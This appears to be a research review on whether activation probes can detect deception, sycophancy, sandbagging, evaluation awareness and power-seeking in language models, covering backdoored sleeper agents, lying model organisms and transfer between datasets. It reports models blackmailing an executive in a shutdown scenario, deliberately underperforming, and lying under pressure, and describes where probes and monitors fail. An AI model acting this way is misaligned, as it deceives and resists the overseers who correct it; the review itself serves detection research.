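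The researchers computed a direction from the difference between the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They used it to score the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The resulting probe had an AUROC above 99%. The year made little difference to its scores on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year.

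However, the year determined what the model was meant to do with a coding question, so the experiment couldn't separate the situation from the action. The signal was also unusually easy to find, as the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. In some middle layers, the activations varied mainly according to whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour. The researchers warned that the training used to implant the behaviour may have created this strong signal, and that it might be absent from a model that became deceptive naturally.

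Haralambiev (2026) objects that this approach assumes a conflict between the model's true goals and its stated behaviour. A power-seeking agent may have no such conflict if it regards extra access as part of doing its job well. In *SysAdmin*, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 hid nothing. When its pass rate fell below the 70% it needed to avoid termination, it wrote that it would go back and fix earlier tasks. Anyone reading its reasoning could see this, but a probe for concealment might not detect it.

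*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tests more directly whether probes can predict an action before the model takes it, and reports negative results on three models.

The first test used the direction that perfectly distinguishes a fine-tuned coding model from the original but raised no alarm in 342 unsafe cases. It is the same kind of direction as the power-seeking one, and the original model is again Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It also raised no alarm in 143 other contexts that the researchers examined just before the model's turn. If the 342 cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was below 0.9%.

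In the second test, Fomin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and tried to predict whether the model would continue it. They could identify the prompt's subject area from the activations at the last token with an AUROC of 0.999. But the best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

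A probe could reach such an AUROC from the subject area alone. Suppose there are three equally common areas, and the model continues unsafe responses 85% of the time in one, 50% in another and 15% in the third. A probe that gives every case in an area the same score, ranked by these rates, has an AUROC of 0.81. Such a probe would fail in a new area, as Fomin and colleagues' probe mostly did. When they trained it on one area and tested it on another, it showed no gain in five of the six pairings.

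The third test used a blackmail scenario with Gemma 3 27B and directions that represent emotions. The scores made sense as descriptions of the text, so the researchers added two controls:

- **A minimal pair.** Two versions of the scenario begin identically and differ only later. Up to the first difference, the activations were indistinguishable. This has to be so in a model where information flows only forwards, but it is a useful reminder. If the model goes on to behave differently in the two versions, a high score during the shared opening can't have predicted the difference.
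- **Concept specificity.** The researchers also steered the model with directions for unrelated concepts such as cats, weather, sports and geography. Next to these, the effect of the emotion directions looked less specific to emotion.

These results show that a probe can pass the usual tests and still give no warning of a harmful action. They cover only particular probes on particular models, so they don't rule out that the activations contain such a warning.

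### Does the model think it is being tested?

Probes can detect, to some extent, whether a prompt looks like a test, which is a property of the situation. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes to separate test prompts from real use in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The probe's score is slightly inflated because they picked the best of 80 layers using the same dataset that produced the score.

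Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers had used to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in AI Liar as tests, 81% in Roleplaying, 94% in a sandbagging set and 100% in an insider-trading set. In some of the scripted conversations, the deceptive versions also tended to look more like tests than the honest ones, although the researchers say this needs more investigation. A probe for deception or power-seeking could therefore gain accuracy by detecting that a scenario is artificial, an advantage it would lose in real use.

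The evaluation-awareness probes may just be detecting the format of the prompt. Benchmark questions usually have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, and ordinary requests don't. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the format and the context separately, and found that the probes responded mostly to the format.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. The two prompts in a pair differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This removes differences in format from the training data but not from the evaluation, which includes real chats from one dataset and school mathematics problems from another, so a probe that still responded to format could separate the two sets.

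### Holding the situation fixed

The best way to separate an action from its situation is to compare runs that start from the same prompt and end differently. Three of the more encouraging results on prediction come closer to doing this than the results above, to varying degrees.

Chan and colleagues gave harmful requests to five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer as safe (a refusal) or unsafe. They scored predictions of these labels by F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that were predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100. On three benchmarks, a linear probe on one of the smaller models scored 69 to 74. The best monitors that read only the text of the reasoning scored 52 to 65, so the activations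 evidently contained information that those monitors missed.

The probe scored about 50 before the model had done any reasoning and 75 to 80 once the reasoning was complete. Random guessing scored about 27, so the request alone accounted for nearly half of the probe's improvement over chance. The rest appeared as the model reasoned, which is better evidence that the probe detects a developing choice. A stricter test would compare only answers to the same request, and the data contain many answers to each one. But the choice is whether to comply with a user, so detecting it isn't evidence that the model has an aim of its own.

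*Goal-Drift Probes* reports much higher scores for predicting failure. A small Qwen model carried out household tasks in a text-based game, and a linear probe predicted failed runs three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.99 on task types held out of training and 0.88 to 0.91 on newly collected runs. It stayed at or above 0.939 after the researchers removed all linear information about how many steps had passed. But probes could identify the agent's task with 83.4% accuracy, and some tasks are harder than others, so the failure probe may partly be detecting task difficulty.

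Task difficulty alone can give a failure predictor a very good score, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, a coding agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 across the 20 attempts, but it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. This problem is almost invisible in larger datasets, because more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs that determine the AUROC come from different tasks or different models.

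The table shows AUROCs for predicting failure in 80,000 coding runs, first over all runs and then only between runs of the same task by the same model. None of these predictors uses activations.

| Information used | All runs | Same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested linear probes on activations from two open models that had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times each. After one to ten turns, the average AUROC within the same task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations could be used to identify the software project and the length of the run so far almost perfectly, but they contained very little information about whether a given attempt would fail.

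This doesn't refute the goal-drift result. Across 17 models in another of the datasets, failures were easier to predict in weaker models and, generally, later in a run. Failure should therefore be relatively easy to predict in a small model three steps away from it, and no one has reported the goal-drift probe's AUROC within the same task. But even a perfect predictor of failure wouldn't detect power-seeking. An agent can lose track of its goal without adopting another, and one that collects unnecessary permissions may still complete its task.

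*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* tested Gemma 3 12B on the same shutdown scenario in every run, and the model chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time. The experiment compared 83 blackmail runs with a matched set in which the model didn't blackmail. When the model first noticed that it had leverage over the executive, probes couldn't reliably predict whether it would use it. By the end of its reasoning, the best AUROC was about 0.74. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* similarly finds that tracking a probe's score throughout a model's reasoning predicts its behaviour better than a single reading does.

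A difference in the prompt can't explain the 0.74, so it is better evidence that a probe can predict an action than the higher scores elsewhere, but it comes from one model in one scenario. By the end of the reasoning, the runs contain different text, so the probe may be detecting a plan that the model has already written down. A text-only baseline would show whether the activations improve the prediction. A probe that predicts blackmail also doesn't reveal the reason for it. The model might be trying to survive, to finish its assigned work, or to play the role that the story seems to set up for it.

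### Decoding goals and plans

Probes can directly decode some information about where an agent is heading. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe, the usual kind, identified only 39.1%. The reconstructed goal was on average less than two squares from the real one, even on the largest grids.

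The reconstructed maps also helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time after the agent had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

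The prompt included the position of the goal, so decoding it recovers part of the situation. The planned moves are closer to an aim because the model has to compute them, but they serve a goal that somebody else set. Finding a goal that nobody gave the agent is harder and was not part of the experiment.

One variant comes close to a small-scale form of power-seeking. The grid contains a key but no door, which makes the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. This fits the definition of acquiring something beyond what the task needs, but Arghal and colleagues suggest it happens because keys are associated with progress in the games described in the model's training data.

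The same grids could be used to test a power-seeking probe with little effort. In grids without a door, the probe should give higher scores when the agent heads for the key than when it ignores it. A probe that only detected the missing door couldn't make this distinction. The probe should also give low scores when the agent heads for a key it needs to open a door, which would rule out a probe that only detected key collecting.

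## How can anyone know that the labels are right?

Every score for a probe compares its output with labels, so errors in the labels limit what the score can mean. Random errors lower the score of even a perfect probe. Consistent errors are harder to notice because a probe can learn them and then score well on test examples whose labels contain the same errors.

Label errors could be common in the "harmful choice" setting of Liars' Bench, where most probes did poorly. A model counts as lying there if it answers a hazardous multiple-choice question correctly when the phrasing is harmless, but wrongly when the user makes the harm obvious. Cooney had a model without safety refusals check the answers marked as correct in Llama's samples. It disagreed with 13% of the labels on "honest" replies and 34% of those on "lies". If all of these disagreements were random label errors, a perfect probe would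 score only 1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765. The real limit is probably higher, because the checking model also makes mistakes, and because a model that believes a wrong answer in the key is still lying when it contradicts that answer.

Labelling sycophantic agreement takes less guesswork than labelling power-seeking, because researchers can use genuine agreement as a control. Whether behaviour counts as power-seeking depends on the model's aims, and models rarely seek power unprompted.

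### Asking the same question twice

The obvious way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a procedure with 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition with a checkable value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask neutrally. The model answers a plain question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions that touch on the same fact. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief, and nothing it says about the proposition can count as a lie.
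2. Ask under pressure. A new prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, as in the Boeing example.
3. Compare. A language model works out which value of the proposition each reply commits to, and a program checks whether the values match. A mismatch is a lie, but an evasive answer is not.

The comparison doesn't use the true value, so a model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate. The method doesn't cover deception by omission.

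Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs on 86.4%. If the mismatches were random mix-ups between lies and honest replies, a perfect probe would score about 0.86 on the automatic labels. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked whether the reply had been true. Its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise its falsehoods afterwards, but it may not have done so as it wrote them.

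The comparison also assumes that the belief measured by the neutral question does not change under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by leaving out prompts that offer "new evidence" or are obviously fictional.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that such precautions are enough. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue that the field's biggest obstacle is that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic.

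One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog still does this when its owner is visibly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Reflexes and strategies may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that caught every strategic lie could still do badly on a test set full of reflexes.

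Role-play causes a different problem, because a model may say something false only as part of a story. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. This counts as a lie under MASK's rule, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked, most of the Google models they tested judged MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have drawn the models' attention to the fiction, so this doesn't show how they interpreted the prompts when answering them. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario in Apollo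 Research's tests, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, comparing the reply with its usual answer would lead us to label it a lie. But Gemini kept to the claim under ordinary questioning, which it did not do when told to "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case the reply was honest.

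Two later studies looked in the activations for changes of belief and got different results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims that the character would have accepted but that are false today, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims only 14% of the time. Prompting also changed the model's words far more than its truth scores.

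Sturgeon and colleagues saw a larger change in a model with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrow harmful data). In that model, falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. So training can shift a model's apparent beliefs, but ordinary role-play seems to leave them mostly intact.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much bigger changes without any further training of the model. The researchers computed a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included "opposite day" prompts in the data used to compute it, so that the direction wouldn't just follow whichever answer the model was expected to give. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which it comes to describe itself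 as a god. By the end, the scores for questions on those subjects had reversed, while the scores for basic science questions had hardly changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

Perhaps a model treats a short role or an obvious story as fiction, but comes to believe what is said in a long conversation. If so, MASK's assumption is more likely to hold for some prompts than for others. However, both studies measure belief with a truth probe. If the probe's score reverses, the belief may have changed, or the probe may have stopped tracking it. The probe also depends on labels, so it can't settle which labels are right.

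### Lies in twelve settings

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the MATS research programme, ran into these problems on a large scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They suspected that earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on text the model hadn't written itself. They therefore collected on-policy lies, which models generate themselves, in a dataset of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

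In one setting, a chess program learns that its developers will delete it if its rating goes above 1200, and then misses a winning move. In another, a star marks a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. The model picks the starred answer and justifies it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

The researchers first labelled replies as MASK does, by comparing answers with and without pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours an answer because it appears to be its own, 46% changed.

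Random variation probably explains many of the changed sycophancy labels. Suppose a hint from the user changes 20 of a model's 100 answers, 12 towards the hint and 8 away from it. The 8 can't be sycophantic, so we can use them to estimate how often answers change by chance. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, about 8 of the 12 changes towards the hint also happened by chance. A rule that labels every change towards the hint as sycophantic would therefore mislabel about 8 of the 12.

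GPT-5's review isn't a perfect standard either. One of the researchers labelled ten examples each of several types, and GPT-5's labels matched the researcher's on all ten for sycophancy, nine for sandbagging, eight for factual lies, seven for unfaithful explanations and six for games. Labels may therefore be more reliable for some behaviours than for others, but these samples are tiny. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 26% to 88%.

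The detectors in this study are fine-tuned language models, not linear probes. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript of their own behaviour and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with one letter. They trained on half the lie types and tested on both halves:

| Lie types | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| In training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
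| Not in training, after fine-tuning | 0.70–0.75 |

On new types of lies, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models with a good prompt. Neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Training on examples of models claiming they couldn't work with pictures made of text characters transferred well to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

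Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from a prompt alone. These scores may be too high, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the same transcripts, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer:

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. The star may influence its choice without influencing the process that writes the justification. The justification is then a plausible guess, and a detector that relies on the model's self-knowledge has nothing to report.
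- Some of the lies may be reflexes. An unsure model might change its answer because of how the user framed the question, without any intention to mislead. A sycophancy detector trained on such cases may learn only what agreement looks like.
- The context may have changed the model's beliefs. A model playing a company spokesperson may, in that role, hold a different view of why a product was recalled. If so, the label is wrong, and the detector learns to notice a change of context.

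As evidence for the first explanation, they note that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" than when asked about themselves. But the third-person prompts also asked for a score from 1 to 100, while the self-report prompts asked for a letter, so the change of person may not fully explain the difference.

The explanations about reflexes and changed beliefs apply fully to linear probes, because they concern the labels rather than the detector. The explanation about self-knowledge applies only partly, because a probe doesn't ask the model to explain itself and could detect the star's influence if any trace remained in the activations it reads. The transfer figures are the least certain to apply to probes. Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes how a model processes the transcript, and Hopkins and colleagues say that activation-based methods may do better. Still, deception probes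 also score nearly perfectly on familiar data and much lower on new data.

### The Did-You-Lie probe

Another way to get labels is to read the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it knows the answer and intends to deny it, the label is hardly in doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that deception a model doesn't write down will be labelled honest, so a detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise only written plans.

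Cooney used this method to build the 13 model organisms from seven designs on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. In one design, the model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Cooney described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's replies, including its reasoning. Another model tidied these up. Cooney then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the tidied replies, so that it behaved this way without instructions.

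Cooney kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the belief. Since the models were trained to produce such reasoning, they might merely be copying it, so Cooney also tested them on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter indirectly. For instance, a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", which uses *allé* if the speaker is a man and *allée* if the speaker is a woman. The organism chose *allée*. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of such cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

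The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations from an extra question at the end of the conversation. To train it, Cooney tells a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. The model says which country a famous city is in, then answers "did you lie?" The probe is trained on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". The examples where the model sticks to the lie keep the probe from relying on the word alone, because they make "no" follow lies as well as honest answers. Other wordings, such as asking whether the answer was truthful, worked slightly less well.

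Cooney tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that were following prompts to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend was loose for the Did-You-Lie probe. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it passed) was 0.82 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested.

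Better labels might explain part of the trend. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer neutral questions more consistently. If the same is true here, the labels for capable models contain fewer errors, and a detector would score higher on those models even if their lies were no easier to detect.

The detectors did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians. The "unrelated questions" method classifies a model by its answers to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

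| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe kept the most signal by balanced accuracy. But its AUROC on the organisms is the same as the Apollo-style probe's, so the two rank replies about equally well. The difference in balanced accuracy comes mostly from the threshold, which Cooney set for both probes using ordinary chat.

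The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the later drop probably comes from the fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe was at chance even with the prompt.

Role-play is a further weakness. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a version of the Did-You-Lie probe on the flat-earther and other characters. On Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was 0.901 when false and correct answers had different prompts, but 0.328 when both had the same character prompt. The correct answer is the lie by the character's standards, and swapping the labels to match would raise the AUROC from 0.328 to 0.672.

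However, the probe doesn't simply track a character's beliefs. In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character privately believed a wrong sum, and the probe still tracked the facts, with an AUROC of 0.993. It scored only 0.141 on the square-bracket test, so instruction-following is the more likely confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe passed both tests but still scored 0.171 on the characters, so there is probably another confound that nobody has identified.

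### Model organisms as a source of labels

With a model organism, researchers know which behaviour they trained and can produce as many examples as they need, but they know much less about why the model behaves that way. Cooney surveyed seven families of open organisms from earlier work and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The creators of three families, including the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game, had checked only that the behaviour appeared.

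Asking the organism about its behaviour is not a reliable way to check the labels. Cooney asked an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, that it had never been trained to show. Its answers falsely confirmed the behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Many organisms and probes in this field are built on that Llama model.

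Verifying the belief also makes the test easier. To prove that an organism is lying, a researcher needs a method that exposes the lie, so the test leaves out lies that no method can expose. Cooney's organisms reveal their beliefs in their reasoning, and a language model that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of the other detectors. Cooney attributes part of this lead to how the organisms were chosen.

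Even an organism with a verified belief may not resemble a model that learned to lie by itself, and Anthropic left open whether its sleeper agents do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automated investigator could identify the subject of each organism's training by comparing the organism's activations with the original model's, even on text about unrelated subjects. Training on broader data would probably leave much weaker traces, so the paper recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training data.

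These strong traces are consistent with the low scores on Cooney's organisms. They are signs of fine-tuning and may be present whether or not the model is lying. They can therefore help a probe tell an organism from the original model, but they help much less in separating the organism's lies from its own honest replies. Cooney's test requires the second distinction, since it includes questions about the user's gender, which the gender organism lies about, and questions about things like hair colour, which it answers honestly.

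Model organisms can therefore make probes look better than they are, if the training leaves an artificial signal, or worse, if the "lie" is only a reflex. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. If an agent reports that it deleted some emails and its tools show that it didn't, the statement can be labelled false without asking what the agent believed. But it is still uncertain whether the agent was misleading its user or had lost track of its work.

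Organisms may be the only practical source of enough examples of power-seeking. An organism trained to collect unneeded permissions would give reliable labels for the act, but researchers would need a test like the French translation to identify the aim behind it. They could check whether the organism also tries to gain access or influence in tasks unlike its training, where permissions never come up. If it doesn't, a probe trained on it has probably learned to detect a habit of collecting permissions rather than power-seeking.

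## How is transfer between behaviours measured, and what does it show?

A probe can fit reliable labels perfectly and still have learned something found only in its training dataset. Researchers check for this by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on others. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples from its own dataset, and the other cells show how well it transfers to different datasets.

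Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built small matrices for two forms of sycophancy. In the factual form, the model corrects a user's false claim but accepts it when the user pushes back. In the opinion form, the model starts neutral and then endorses the user's opinion. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
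|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half of each | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Scores are best compared within a column, because they share a test set. Baez and colleagues compare along the rows instead, and find that Gemma's factual probe loses 0.07 when tested on opinions. But even a probe trained on opinions scores only 0.93 on that test set, so most of the loss comes from the test set being harder. On opinions, the factual probe scores 0.02 lower than the opinion-trained probe for Gemma and 0.31 lower for Llama.

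The two forms of sycophancy therefore look closely related in Gemma and loosely related in Llama. The cosine similarity between their steering directions is consistent with this, at 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. However, each model wrote its own replies, so the test examples also differed between the models. In Llama, the direction that best separated the classes accounted for 84.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.1% in Gemma. Such a large difference may come from something more obvious than sycophancy, such as the way Llama words its concessions.

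A transfer matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. Luikham's probes, for instance, transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round.

### Reversed scores and misleading averages

In 2026, an independent researcher tested probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher used Apollo Research's datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, with replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When they were trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average of 30 tests was 0.468. Some tests scored well below 0.5, which means the probe ranked the classes backwards.

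The results behind that average include a consistent pattern, although the average alone suggests that almost nothing transferred. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, so reversing the sign of their scores would have given AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.843. These five results average about 0.21, so the other 25 must average about 0.52.

Averaging AUROCs lets opposite results cancel out. A probe that scores 0.9 on one dataset and 0.1 on another has the same average as a probe that scores 0.5 on both. Averaging the distance from 0.5 would distinguish them, giving 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second. But this measures only whether the probe responds to something related to the label, in either direction. Without labelled examples, an operator couldn't tell that a probe was reversed, and would mostly investigate honest replies if they trusted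 it.

The datasets' different formats may explain the reversal. The role-play replies are free conversation and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers, so a feature that accompanies deception in one could accompany honesty in the other. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1-billion-parameter model gave an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests an easy shortcut was available.

The reversal also depends on how the researcher builds the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested the same transfer on Llama-3.1-8B and got 0.606, compared with the independent researcher's 0.157. They read a layer about halfway through the model rather than a quarter of the way through, rescaled the activations and used a somewhat different selection of replies. Nobody has tested which of these changes mattered most.

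Other studies show how much a single cell can vary. Luikham trained a probe on instructed prompts and applied it to spontaneous replies. Its accuracy was 50% at layers 20 and 25, and 87% at layer 35. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the instructions in the training data can also change a score greatly. A cell therefore describes one probe and two datasets, and may not hold for the two behaviours in general.

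Averages can also overstate transfer if the datasets are too similar. In *Rift* (2026), probes on a small Qwen model transferred between lies about geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six cells. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probes may have learned to detect that template. Adding more topics to such a matrix would raise its average without showing whether the probes work on a different kind of deception.

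### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a matrix with much greater variety. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: Paris is the capital of France.
- Logical: if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
- Fictional: Peter Pan can fly.
- Ethical: a verdict on whether a described action is wrong.

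The ethical set has 4,000 examples and the others have about 1,200 each. Google's Gemini wrote most of the statements and their negations. It made claims false in varied ways so that a probe couldn't rely on the word "not".

Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions, first without any hint and then with a biography of an expert user who favoured one of the answers. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, which happened in only 8.5% of cases.

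Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, but in the honest version the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both versions, so this is a form of the genuine-agreement control that Bajwa and Poesio didn't run.

For expectation-inverted lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies, because they violate what the user expects, and the false ones as honest. The matrix also includes Apollo's datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging.

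They used logistic regression on activations from layer 33, averaged over the reply. The main results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | The two kinds of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

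The truth probes also transferred to some of Apollo's datasets. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

The sycophancy result is good evidence that a sycophancy probe detects more than agreement plus falsehood. All the replies agree with the user, so agreement can't explain an AUROC above 0.95. If the probe relied only on the falsehood that the truth probes detect, those probes should also have done well on sycophantic lies, and they didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive because each reply is only something like "I believe the best answer is (D)", so a truth probe has to detect falsehood from a letter, and averaging over the reply may dilute what little signal there is.

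The AUROC of 0.28 depends partly on how the training data was labelled. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying learns to give true statements high scores, so it should rank ordinary statements backwards. If the labels had been based on factual truth instead, the same data would have produced the opposite direction and an AUROC of 0.72.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

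A probe can miss a shared direction if its training data contain a stronger signal that predicts the labels only in those data. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that a model has no general representation of truth, although researchers have sometimes drawn that conclusion.

Suppose falsehood shifts activations by 1 along the horizontal axis in two datasets. In dataset A, false statements are also longer, which shifts their activations by 3 along the vertical axis. In dataset B, they are shorter, which shifts their activations by −3. A probe trained on A by taking the difference of means has direction (1, 3). On B, it scores false statements 8 lower than true ones on average, since 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so it ranks most examples backwards. The direction (1, 0) would work in both datasets, and training on equal amounts of A and B recovers it because the shifts from length cancel out.

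Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed something similar in a real model. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The required answer is always the same as the true value with an ally and always the opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either one.

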